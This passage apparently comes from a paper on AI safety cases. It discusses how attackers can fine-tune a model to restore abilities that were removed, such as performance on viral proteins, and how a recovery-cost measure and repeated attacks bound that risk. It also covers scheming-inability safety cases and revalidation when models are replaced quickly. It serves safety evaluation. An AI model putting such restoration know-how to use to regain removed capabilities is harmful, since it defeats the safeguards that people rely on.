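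The comparison with pumps is weakest on hostile intent, because pumps fail through wear and mistakes, while people will look for the easiest way to restore a model's missing ability and can keep trying. Restoring it also does little damage to the model's other abilities. When Maiwald and colleagues restored performance on viral proteins at 650 million parameters, they closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats, while the error on other proteins rose by only 0.011 to 0.026. The developer can add to this pressure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls it a fundamental concern that a developer will be working to build many of the abilities that would undermine its own safety case.

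A developer can respond by including attacks in the measurement, as the recovery cost is meant to do, and by treating the result as provisional. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. By the same reasoning, Alder's 100 million tokens are an upper bound on what an attacker needs. The developer should repeat the attack with newer methods and lower the limit for all successors if one succeeds with fewer tokens.

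Finally, a model may have a successor within weeks, whereas a reactor runs for decades. Reviewers can keep up by approving classes of change in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses more frequent releases by combining tests that a company can run often with periodic deeper checks on whether those tests still work. Sun and colleagues offer a stronger solution for agents that choose among a fixed set of analyses. If developers validate every permitted route at once, they can later replace the model or edit its prompts without new simulations, as long as the routes stay the same. A language model that writes free text has no such list of routes, so a filtered model would still need a test for each version. According to Reynolds, the intended use may be impractical if a developer releases versions faster than it can run even the reduced test, because rapid turnover does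 not make evidence about an earlier model apply to a later one.
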